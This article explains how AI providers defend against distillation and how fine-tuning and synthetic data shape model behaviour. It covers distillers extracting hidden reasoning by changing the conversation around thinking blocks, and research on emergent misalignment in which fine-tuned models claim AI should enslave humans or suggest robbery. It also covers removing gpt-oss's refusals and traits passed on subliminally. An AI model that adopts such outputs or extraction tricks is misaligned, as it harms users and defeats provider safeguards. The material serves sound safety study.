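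Plenty of legitimate work looks the same. A benchmark consists of hundreds or thousands of similar questions about one skill. Web Directions' *Anthropic Distillation & How Models Cheat*, a summary of a podcast with Nathan Lambert and Sebastian Raschka, mentions that large-scale evaluation is hard to tell from distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that most distillation is fairly benign and consists of using a lot of model output to clean up data the developer already has.

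Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a provider can only search traffic that it keeps. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) require 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models unless the company expressly authorises an exception. The rule may serve several purposes, but a law firm that can't let outsiders store its clients' documents would need an exception to use these models.

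### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. That sounds like a good detector, but it flags 950 distillers and 9,990 other customers. The chance that a flagged account really belongs to a distiller is:

$$P(\text{distiller} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95 \times 1{,}000}{0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000} = \frac{950}{10{,}940} \approx 9\%$$

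Roughly ten innocent customers are flagged for every distiller, because innocent customers far outnumber distillers. The table shows some ways to improve this ratio, using the same invented provider.

| Test | Distillers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Two independent tests, both positive | 903 | 100 | 90% |
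| Original test, used only on 20,000 new accounts that include 500 distillers | 475 | 195 | 71% |

The third row shows why Anthropic emphasizes coordination between accounts. A suspicious prompt is weak evidence by itself, but much stronger if the account shares a payment method with 200 others. The 90% figure is optimistic, however, because it holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. A university group running a big evaluation from several linked accounts could easily trigger both.

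Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its newest classifier, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This rate seems to apply to requests, not accounts. If the rate were 0.1% and mistakes were random, a programmer who sent 700 requests in a week would have a 50% chance of at least one wrongful block. But the mistakes probably cluster, so that most customers never see one and a few people with unusual work see them often.

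The accuracy a flag needs depends on what the provider does with it. A 9% chance of distillation is a decent reason to ask a customer for identification, but it is far too low to justify closing their account or corrupting their data.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers also hide reasoning traces. Since its Claude 4 models, Anthropic has shown API customers only summaries of the reasoning, though it still charges them for every reasoning token.

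In a test by Anthropic, 许 reports, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Training on summaries thus raised the failure rate from 19.6% to 28.2%, which is a serious handicap, but the resulting model is still very useful. The student's score before any distillation would show how much of the teacher's contribution the summaries removed.

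Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API sends it to the customer in encrypted "thinking blocks", and the customer's software returns them with the next message. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to reveal the hidden text by changing the conversation around a block. In response, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude wrote the block. If they aren't, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the reasoning and continues.

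Anthropic first applied the check to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts, as in the table's last row. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its latest and most powerful models, the check applies to all accounts. The technical documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, adds that reasoning from some models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. A distiller who loses an account therefore can't continue the same transcripts from a new one.

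Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports that "early evidence" suggests the new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. At those rates, a campaign that once collected 800,000 reasoning traces would now get between 8,000 and 80,000.

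Besides the checks on thinking blocks, 许 describes a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. Since 24 September it has again charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Distillers now pay for repeated attempts, and so do customers whose requests Anthropic blocks by mistake.

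The 90% to 99% figure deserves some caution. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so a distiller who found an undetected route would be counted as part of the reduction. The figure also covers only reasoning, and anyone with an account can still get Claude's final answers and computer code. Distillers can also move to a less protected model, as Anthropic warns in urging other companies to build similar defences.

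Anthropic says these defences cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $15 per million tokens, the Sonnet output price in the previous section, each trillion would be worth $15 million, though input tokens cost less. The defences also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier turns, which now fails the check. Their developers have to change the software or let Claude lose its reasoning and use more tokens redoing it.

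### Editing answers so that they teach less

Researchers have also tried to make the visible text worse for training while keeping it useful to read. The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling, published in 2025. As the teacher writes, it favours tokens that would harm a student trained on them. In simplified form, it replaces the teacher's probability $p_T(y)$ for each possible next token $y$ with:

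$$p'(y) \propto p_T(y)\, e^{\lambda d(y)}$$

Here $d(y)$ estimates how much a student's errors would increase if it were trained on that token. The defender calculates this estimate using a small stand-in student. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the teacher's output is unchanged. Suppose the teacher gives a good next step a probability of 0.7 and a misleading one 0.3. If $\lambda d$ is 0 for the good step and 1 for the misleading one, the misleading step's probability rises to 0.54.

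The example also shows the drawback, since the teacher now takes the misleading step more often than not. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Answer-then-Edit* that, on a set of school maths problems, the method reduced a student's performance by 37.88% but also lowered the teacher's accuracy by 19.03%. They also tested DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to produce misleading text. DOGe preserved the teacher's reasoning ability but made the student only 4.38% worse.

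Li and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by editing the reasoning after the teacher has finished. A small model reduces the reasoning to an outline of steps, a program merges some of the steps, and the teacher rewrites the result in dense, formal prose. The final answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't drop. Trace rewriting by Ma and colleagues, described earlier, also keeps the answer.

Altering a model's reasoning may also cause problems for people who want to read it. Li and colleagues applied in reverse cognitive load theory, which explains why badly presented material is hard for human students to learn from. They report that the edited text still reads naturally. But a teenager using the model to understand algebra is also trying to learn from the steps, and text designed to obstruct learning would probably obstruct the teenager too.

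It is also unclear how well these defences would survive a determined distiller. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without stating three things about the opponent:

- the query budget, meaning how many times the distiller can call the teacher
- the data budget, meaning how many different prompts the distiller has
- the interface profile, meaning what the API lets customers send, what the provider does to the answers, and what comes back

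Earlier studies mostly assumed a distiller who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the original models and 5,231 maths problems, but made the distiller slightly more competent. Basic clean-up of the collected text alone recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of five settings. When the distiller could also use one optional API feature, it did so at all five, given enough queries. The same defence can therefore appear to reduce a student's accuracy by 40% or by only a few percent.

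In their most damaging result, Libon and colleagues gave the distiller only as many queries as an honest customer would need. A defence that makes the teacher wrong more often forces honest customers to ask again to get a correct answer, so strengthening the defence also raised the distiller's query limit. At the stronger settings, that limit was enough for a nearly full recovery.

This was one defence, tested on small models and school maths. A distiller can easily check maths answers and discard bad ones, so altered answers might work better for legal advice or long essays. But *Answer-then-Edit* also sets up the problem with one trace per question, so its good results need the same kind of retest. Libon and colleagues worry that a company or regulator might rely on a weak defence and stop looking for a better one, which could be worse than having no defence.

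### Secretly worse answers

Despite this evidence, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies in September 2026 to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to reduce the benefit of distillation. Distillers will switch accounts if they get an error message, but they may waste weeks training on slightly bad data.

That is a good argument if the provider has identified the right account. But with the first detector in the table, about ten innocent customers would get altered answers for every distiller. The agencies also report that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A normal customer has no such system and no reason to think they need one, so secretly altered answers could easily do more damage to honest users than to the companies they target.

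Evaluators are probably the worst affected, since their traffic looks like distillation. If a model answers 90% of a benchmark correctly and the provider's defence cuts its accuracy by a fifth, the evaluator would publish a score of 72% without knowing it was wrong. If the benchmark measured dangerous abilities, such as hacking, the model would appear safer than the version other customers were using. A government that relied on the test could then approve a model it should have restricted.

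An academic could spend months explaining a weakness that other researchers would fail to reproduce, because it existed only in the answers sent to one laboratory. Altered answers may also harm paying customers whose uses are allowed. The insurer from earlier, for example, has an OpenAI model label 100,000 letters for its own classifier, as the May 2025 terms allow. A detector might flag these requests because they are repetitive, and the insurer would then receive spoiled labels.

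Libon and colleagues cite leaked Claude Code source code showing that the API silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions to defend against distillation.

A bigger dispute followed the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic had given the model invisible safeguards that would have limited competitors' use of it to develop other AI models. AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026), a machine-written summary, instead says the safeguards targeted suspected distillation. WIRED's account is more reliable because it quotes Anthropic describing the safeguards as being for "frontier LLM development", which would cover a lot of work that doesn't involve distillation.

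Researchers objected that hidden changes could corrupt their evaluations, and Anthropic conceded within days, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an explanation quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had thought it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with very few false alarms.

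This is an advantage of secrecy, and there's no reason to think Anthropic made it up. But customers can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company would have had trouble finding out how many there were. According to AI Brief, Anthropic said it would instead visibly send affected requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic apologised for the hidden change, but three months later the agencies recommended hidden changes of the same kind.

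### Notice and appeal

Telling customers about a restriction solves most of the problem for evaluators. If the API reports that Opus 4.8 answered a question, the evaluator can leave that answer out of Fable's score. Anthropic's checks on reasoning are similarly visible to a developer who looks, because the API either returns an error or lists the thinking blocks it dropped.

Notice helps distillers by telling them that the provider has spotted them. But closing their accounts tells them the same thing, and Anthropic closes accounts by the tens of thousands. The extra information seems a minor drawback compared with misleading everyone else.

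An appeal process would let wrongly flagged customers get their access back. If a tenth of the 9,990 innocent customers in the example appealed, and each case took 20 minutes, a provider would need only about 333 hours of staff time, or eight weeks' work for one person. Distillers could appeal too, but they would have to explain why their account shares a credit card with hundreds of others. The provider would have to tell customers about restrictions they can't see, since they wouldn't otherwise know to appeal.

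Providers could also register trusted evaluators in advance and exempt them from the defences. This would protect the big testing organisations, but it lets a company choose who evaluates it, and the company might exclude newcomers who ask awkward questions. Registered evaluators would also test a slightly different service from the one the public gets.

A sensible rule would be for providers to respond to weak evidence only with visible and reversible steps, such as an identity check or slower service. If they secretly alter answers at all, they should do so only when several kinds of evidence connect a group of accounts, and they should keep a record that an outside auditor can inspect.

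### Making distillation unprofitable

Providers could also try to remove the financial reason for distillation. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study this with an economic model of two firms. An incumbent sells a model of quality $q_1$ at price $p_1$. A competitor buys $n$ tokens from it, trains a student, and sells that at price $p_2$. The student's quality is:

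$$q_2 = q_{\max} - \frac{k}{n^t}$$

The constants $k$ and $t$ describe how efficiently the student learns. The student improves with more tokens, with diminishing returns, but never reaches the incumbent's quality because $q_{\max}$ is below $q_1$. Each user places a value $s$ on quality and buys whichever model gives the larger $sq - p$, or neither if both are negative.

Suppose $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the incumbent offers quality 10 at a price of 5. On its own it sells to everyone with $s$ above 0.5, which is half the market. Now a competitor offers quality 6 at a price of 2. The incumbent keeps only users with $s$ above 0.75, so its share falls to 25%. The competitor gets 42%, and the share of people with no model falls from 50% to 33%. The incumbent has lost half its customers, but users as a group are better off. (These prices are only an illustration, and the firms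 in the paper choose theirs to maximise profit.)

Sen and colleagues find that if the incumbent can detect distillation reliably, a large enough finite penalty will always deter it completely. Users then lose the cheaper model, and the incumbent can charge monopoly prices. The result also assumes that someone can collect the penalty, which seems doubtful when the distiller is a company in China using false names.

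If detection is unreliable, the incumbent can distil its own model and sell the smaller version cheaply. In the example, it might release a quality-6 model at a price of 1.5 and take the competitor's customers. Sen and colleagues show that this can drive a distiller out of the market or discourage it from distilling as much, while users keep some of the benefit of competition. Whether this is profitable depends on how cheaply the incumbent can produce and run the second model. Unlike altering answers, it doesn't require the incumbent to guess which customers are distillers.

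The strategy is less promising against the companies that American providers complain about most. In the model, the competitor wants to earn money by selling tokens, but Moonshot and Alibaba give away the weights of many of their models, and no incumbent can undercut a free download.

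## Fine-tuning by customers: hosted services and released weights

Fine-tuning services let customers change a model rather than copy it. The provider's control over the altered model depends mostly on who holds the weights. OpenAI, for example, can switch off an altered model if it keeps the weights, but not if the customer downloads them.

### One job on OpenAI's service

The insurer from earlier wants a model that writes claims letters in its own style. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out the steps. The insurer prepares a file in which each line is one example: a query and the letter a good employee would send in reply. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The insurer has several thousand, so it can hold some back to test the fine-tuned model.

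The insurer uploads the file, and OpenAI screens it. Customers mostly notice the screening when it goes wrong. In the developer-forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer complains that OpenAI rejected apparently clean files as "unsafe" without explaining why. Another is angry that they spent time and money on a dataset and OpenAI blocked it a month later.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform, gives customers more information. It automatically checks training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tells the customer which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge for the job. Data screening has known limits, so both companies also test the finished model.

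OpenAI trains the model on its own computers, saves a copy, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and keeps the last three. If the model starts to memorise old letters instead of learning how to write new ones, the insurer can go back to an earlier copy.

OpenAI then tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. None of the 13 specifically covers deception or insecure code, although a vague category for advice that violates OpenAI's policies might catch some cases.

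If the model passes, the insurer gets a model name to put in its software. The insurer sends queries to OpenAI and never receives the weights, so OpenAI can still filter those queries, investigate a complaint or close the account. One of OpenAI's interfaces stores responses for 30 days by default, so there may be a record.

### Who can still start a job

By late 2026 the insurer could do all this only if it was already a regular user. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning on 7 May to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also shut out those that hadn't queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

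The models on offer are also old. OpenAI's guide lists three versions of GPT-4.1, all from April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled the smallest for shutdown in October 2026. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in December 2026 starts with a 20-month-old model. Since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, a customer who wants a strong custom model is probably better off with open weights. This pushes customers away from the services that give providers the most control.

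Microsoft is keeping some older models available for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's developer blog, says current customers can keep training both models. Hundreds of customers have put trillions of tokens through their fine-tuned versions.

Other companies have built businesses on fine-tuning open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, opened its Tinker service to everyone in December 2025 (*Tinker*). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises "custom models you own", based on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

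| Service | Who can start a job in December 2026 | Models | Who can hold the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisations already using fine-tuned models, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI |
| Microsoft Foundry | Current customers of these models | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Microsoft |
| Tinker | Anyone who signs up | Open-weight models from several developers, including Thinking Machines | The customer, once the base model's weights are public |
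| Together AI | Its customers | Open-weight models | The customer, who owns the result |

### Taking the weights away

Tinker gives customers much more control over training than OpenAI does. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that customers write their own training program, which calls four functions on Tinker's computers. These functions generate text, calculate how the weights should change, make the change, and save the result. Customers also choose the data, the loss and any rewards. The models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

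The company also publishes training recipes, including one for on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates its own answers and a teacher model scores them. A customer can therefore use Tinker to distil one open-weight model into another, if both licences allow it.

Thinking Machines Lab promises customers that they own their content and that it never trains on that content. But the provider of a fine-tuning service can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access, as the company points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than queries alone, but thinks it is still less risky than releasing the weights.

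All of those powers depend on the model staying on the provider's computers. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model to write fraudulent emails. OpenAI could reject the training file, block the finished model, notice the emails or close the account. Thinking Machines could catch the same person while they were training or running the model on Tinker. After the person downloaded the model, only outsiders such as email companies and the police could stop them.

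A provider can still set terms of use for weights it has released. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers downloaded weights and any modified version. It forbids using them for fraud, malicious code, weapons capable of mass casualties and many other purposes. It also forbids removing a model's safeguards for any of these purposes.

That last clause is most naturally read as a rule about intent. A researcher may remove a model's refusals to study what it can do, but a fraudster may not remove them to write scam emails. Thinking Machines can't see what either does with a downloaded copy, so it would usually have to wait for evidence of harm.

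Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the licence for Inkling, the company's first open-weight model, as Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people may use software for. It is legally unclear how that fits with the policy's long list of banned purposes. The policy is meant to bind anyone who uses the weights, but a person who got them from a friend could argue that they had never agreed to it. Laws in New York and the European Union treat some modified models separately, but no law can recall copies people have already made.

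Thinking Machines has tried to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. When it launched a newer model on 5 November, it let customers fine-tune the model immediately but not download the results (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). It planned to release the weights and the customers' checkpoints the following week, once outside testers had finished.

During that period the company had roughly the same powers that OpenAI has over its own service. A week is long enough for testers to find an obvious problem and for the company to cancel the release. It is probably too short to learn much from customers, since someone planning a crime has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded.

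### Insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour

Providers screen training data for content that looks harmful. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a narrow dataset about an ordinary technical task can make a model behave worse in general. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user.

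The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Researchers call this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, emergent misalignment.

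Betley and colleagues also trained models on comparison datasets, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not cause the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class.

Only the users' requests differed between the two insecure datasets, yet one produced a model that misbehaved broadly and the other didn't.

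A toy calculation shows how the request could matter so much. Suppose a model's answers come from a helpful character with probability 99% and from a malicious one with probability 1%. Asked for ordinary code, the helpful character writes something insecure 1% of the time and the malicious character does so 90% of the time. After one insecure answer, the probability of the malicious character becomes:

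$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{insecure}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 48\%$$

A second insecure answer raises the probability of the malicious character to 99%. But if the user asks for insecure code for a class, both characters would supply it 90% of the time, so that probability stays at 1% however many examples the model trains on. The numbers are made up, and fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but later experiments suggest that something similar happens inside the models.

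### What the replications found

The most thorough follow-up came from OpenAI itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result with insecure code, then tried eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

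The researchers tested the models with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, a stricter standard than the original one. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers still caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

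Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This may partly reflect the scoring, because models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd replies, which the researchers classed as incoherent.

Wang and colleagues then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features with similar effects in four open-weight models. By strengthening a single feature, they got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time from models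 that had behaved well before.

Broad misalignment appeared again when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. The model received only a score, with no text from a badly behaved teacher. The experiment tested whether distillation alone could explain the earlier misalignment. In that case, a model instructed to be wrong had written most of the training answers, so the student might have copied that model's bad character along with its mistakes. A teacher can pass on traits even through data that looks unrelated to them.

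Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect also isn't just the loss of refusals that Budathoki and colleagues saw after ordinary further training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) adds that harmless versions of the same datasets don't produce comparable misalignment, and that other researchers have reproduced the effect in several model families, even when the training changed only a small part of the model.

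*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found high rates of misaligned answers in three models, one fine-tuned narrowly on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight to each of 168 questions outside its training subject. The medical model's answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time, the sports model's 27.3% and the finance model's 34.5%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 20% for GPT-4o, because the questions and the scoring were different.

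### How easily a customer could cause it by accident

This would probably happen less easily than those rates suggest. The researchers designed their datasets to be consistently wrong, and Wang and colleagues found that the effect depended on how much of the data was incorrect. An insurer whose staff made an error in one letter out of a hundred would have a much smaller share of incorrect data.

Whether people or models wrote the training data also seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination, didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based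 on the same content did.

That comparison doesn't prove machine-written text is more dangerous, because a story and a question-and-answer pair also differ in format. Still, a customer who has a model write thousands of training examples is doing something closer to the risky experiments than a customer who uploads old letters.

Repairing the damage also takes little data. After training a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment completely with 200 harmless examples, a thirtieth of the number that had caused it. But somebody has to notice the problem first. A provider that tests every finished model has a decent chance of noticing it, while a small company that downloads its checkpoint might test the model only on the task it was trained for.

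A software firm might build a coding assistant by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 old code samples, bought from a contractor who never checked them for security holes. A rule against malicious fine-tuning wouldn't cover the firm, because it has no bad intentions. A ban on insecure code in training data would cover it, but would also prohibit the harmless teaching dataset and miss the bad advice about cars. An inspector couldn't tell the two code datasets apart by reading the answers, because the answers are the same.

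Testing the finished model works better, provided the tests cover more than the customer's own task. OpenAI's 13 categories include illegal acts, so they would probably catch the suggestion to rob a bank, but they might miss a model that calmly explains why AI should rule over people.

### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

The developer of an open-weight model can act on test results only before releasing it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests. That tells you little about what an attacker could do after training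 the model further.

The researchers imagined an attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars and experience in reinforcement learning, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training system, they first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then tried to make it better at biology by training it with access to a web browser, and better at hacking by training it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

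| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with OpenAI's o3, a closed model | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the best, but often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Compared with people | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline; solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

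The competing open-weight models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In external biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with browsing.

OpenAI compared these results with its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then released the original version.

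The extra hacking practice helped very little. The model was already willing to attempt the puzzles, and most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up on good ideas too early, not from gaps in security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. Halving the data seems to have made little difference, though stricter filtering could still help make open models safe.

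### What the study could have missed

Wallace and colleagues list most of the obvious objections themselves. One is that they didn't maliciously fine-tune the rival models, so they compared a worst-case gpt-oss with ordinary versions of the others. But this makes releasing gpt-oss look riskier than it was, so the objection is a weak argument against OpenAI's decision.

Their estimate of what an attacker could achieve is more doubtful. The training sets were fairly small, the model had only basic tools, and the team didn't try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Somebody who downloads gpt-oss today can also use training methods and agent software that didn't exist in August 2025, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

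A bigger flaw in comparing a new model with existing open models is that small increases add up. If each developer may release a model that scores three points higher than the best one available, ten releases in a row could raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

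OpenAI also designed the attack, set the threshold and decided whether the result was good enough. SecureBio's tests helped, and the researchers thanked several outside groups for feedback, but a company with a model ready to launch has an interest in finding that the model passes.

### Whether other developers followed

Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines ran its own fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case abilities, and it credited OpenAI with the framework. It also brought in four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

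This is the same kind of comparison that OpenAI made, so it has the same problem with gradual increases. Thinking Machines went a little further, though. It argued that being less dangerous than the most dangerous open model is not sufficient, and considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use because it is accessible and customisable. Wallace and colleagues had acknowledged that their test scores did not account for ease of fine-tuning.

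At least one other developer has left malicious fine-tuning out of its safety tests, assuming that the likely attacker isn't an expert in building language models. That was more reasonable when fine-tuning a large model meant renting chips and hiring engineers to keep them running. Tinker now runs the hardware for anyone who signs up, and Thinking Machines writes its recipes for coding agents as well as for people. A developer who expects only amateur attackers should at least test what an amateur can do with a rented service and an AI agent to write the code.

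## Subliminal learning: what synthetic data carries beyond its visible content

A provider that screens a training file can only catch what is visible in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through text unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, and Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) presents it as evidence that developers need more thorough safety checks.

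### A preference for owls

The main experiment starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the teacher continues the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The researchers discard any answer containing anything but numbers in the requested format. They fine-tune the second copy, the student, on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about owls. Then they ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

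Student models trained on a teacher model's number lists named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or simple maths reasoning.

Besides the harmless preference for owls, the researchers tested a misaligned teacher. Nature Asia's *LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* reports that the student model gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. Hughes's Live Science article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, takes its title from one of these answers.

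To test whether training on any list of numbers would change a model's favourite animal, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. That student's internal activity barely shifted in the direction associated with each animal, while the students of animal-loving teachers shifted strongly. The order of the numbers also matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues eliminated the effect by shuffling the numbers within each answer.

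The most informative comparison used teachers and students with different base models (the trained models they start from). *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers had encoded "owl" in a way that any model could decode, the Qwen student should have learned the preference too.

### Why the starting point matters

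Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step on an objective of its own, which could be liking owls or recognising digits. If $L_T$ is the loss for that objective and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step, the teacher's weights change by:

$$\Delta\theta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

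The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which can be completely unrelated to the objective. Let $J$ record how much each of those outputs changes when each weight changes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the student's step in essentially this form, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number:

$$\Delta\theta_S = \alpha\,J^\top J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

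Combining the two equations gives the approximate change in the student's loss on the teacher's objective:

$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^\top \Delta\theta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the loss falls or stays the same. A small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, therefore can't move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's own objective. The loss stays the same only if the teacher's training had no effect on the outputs the student copies.

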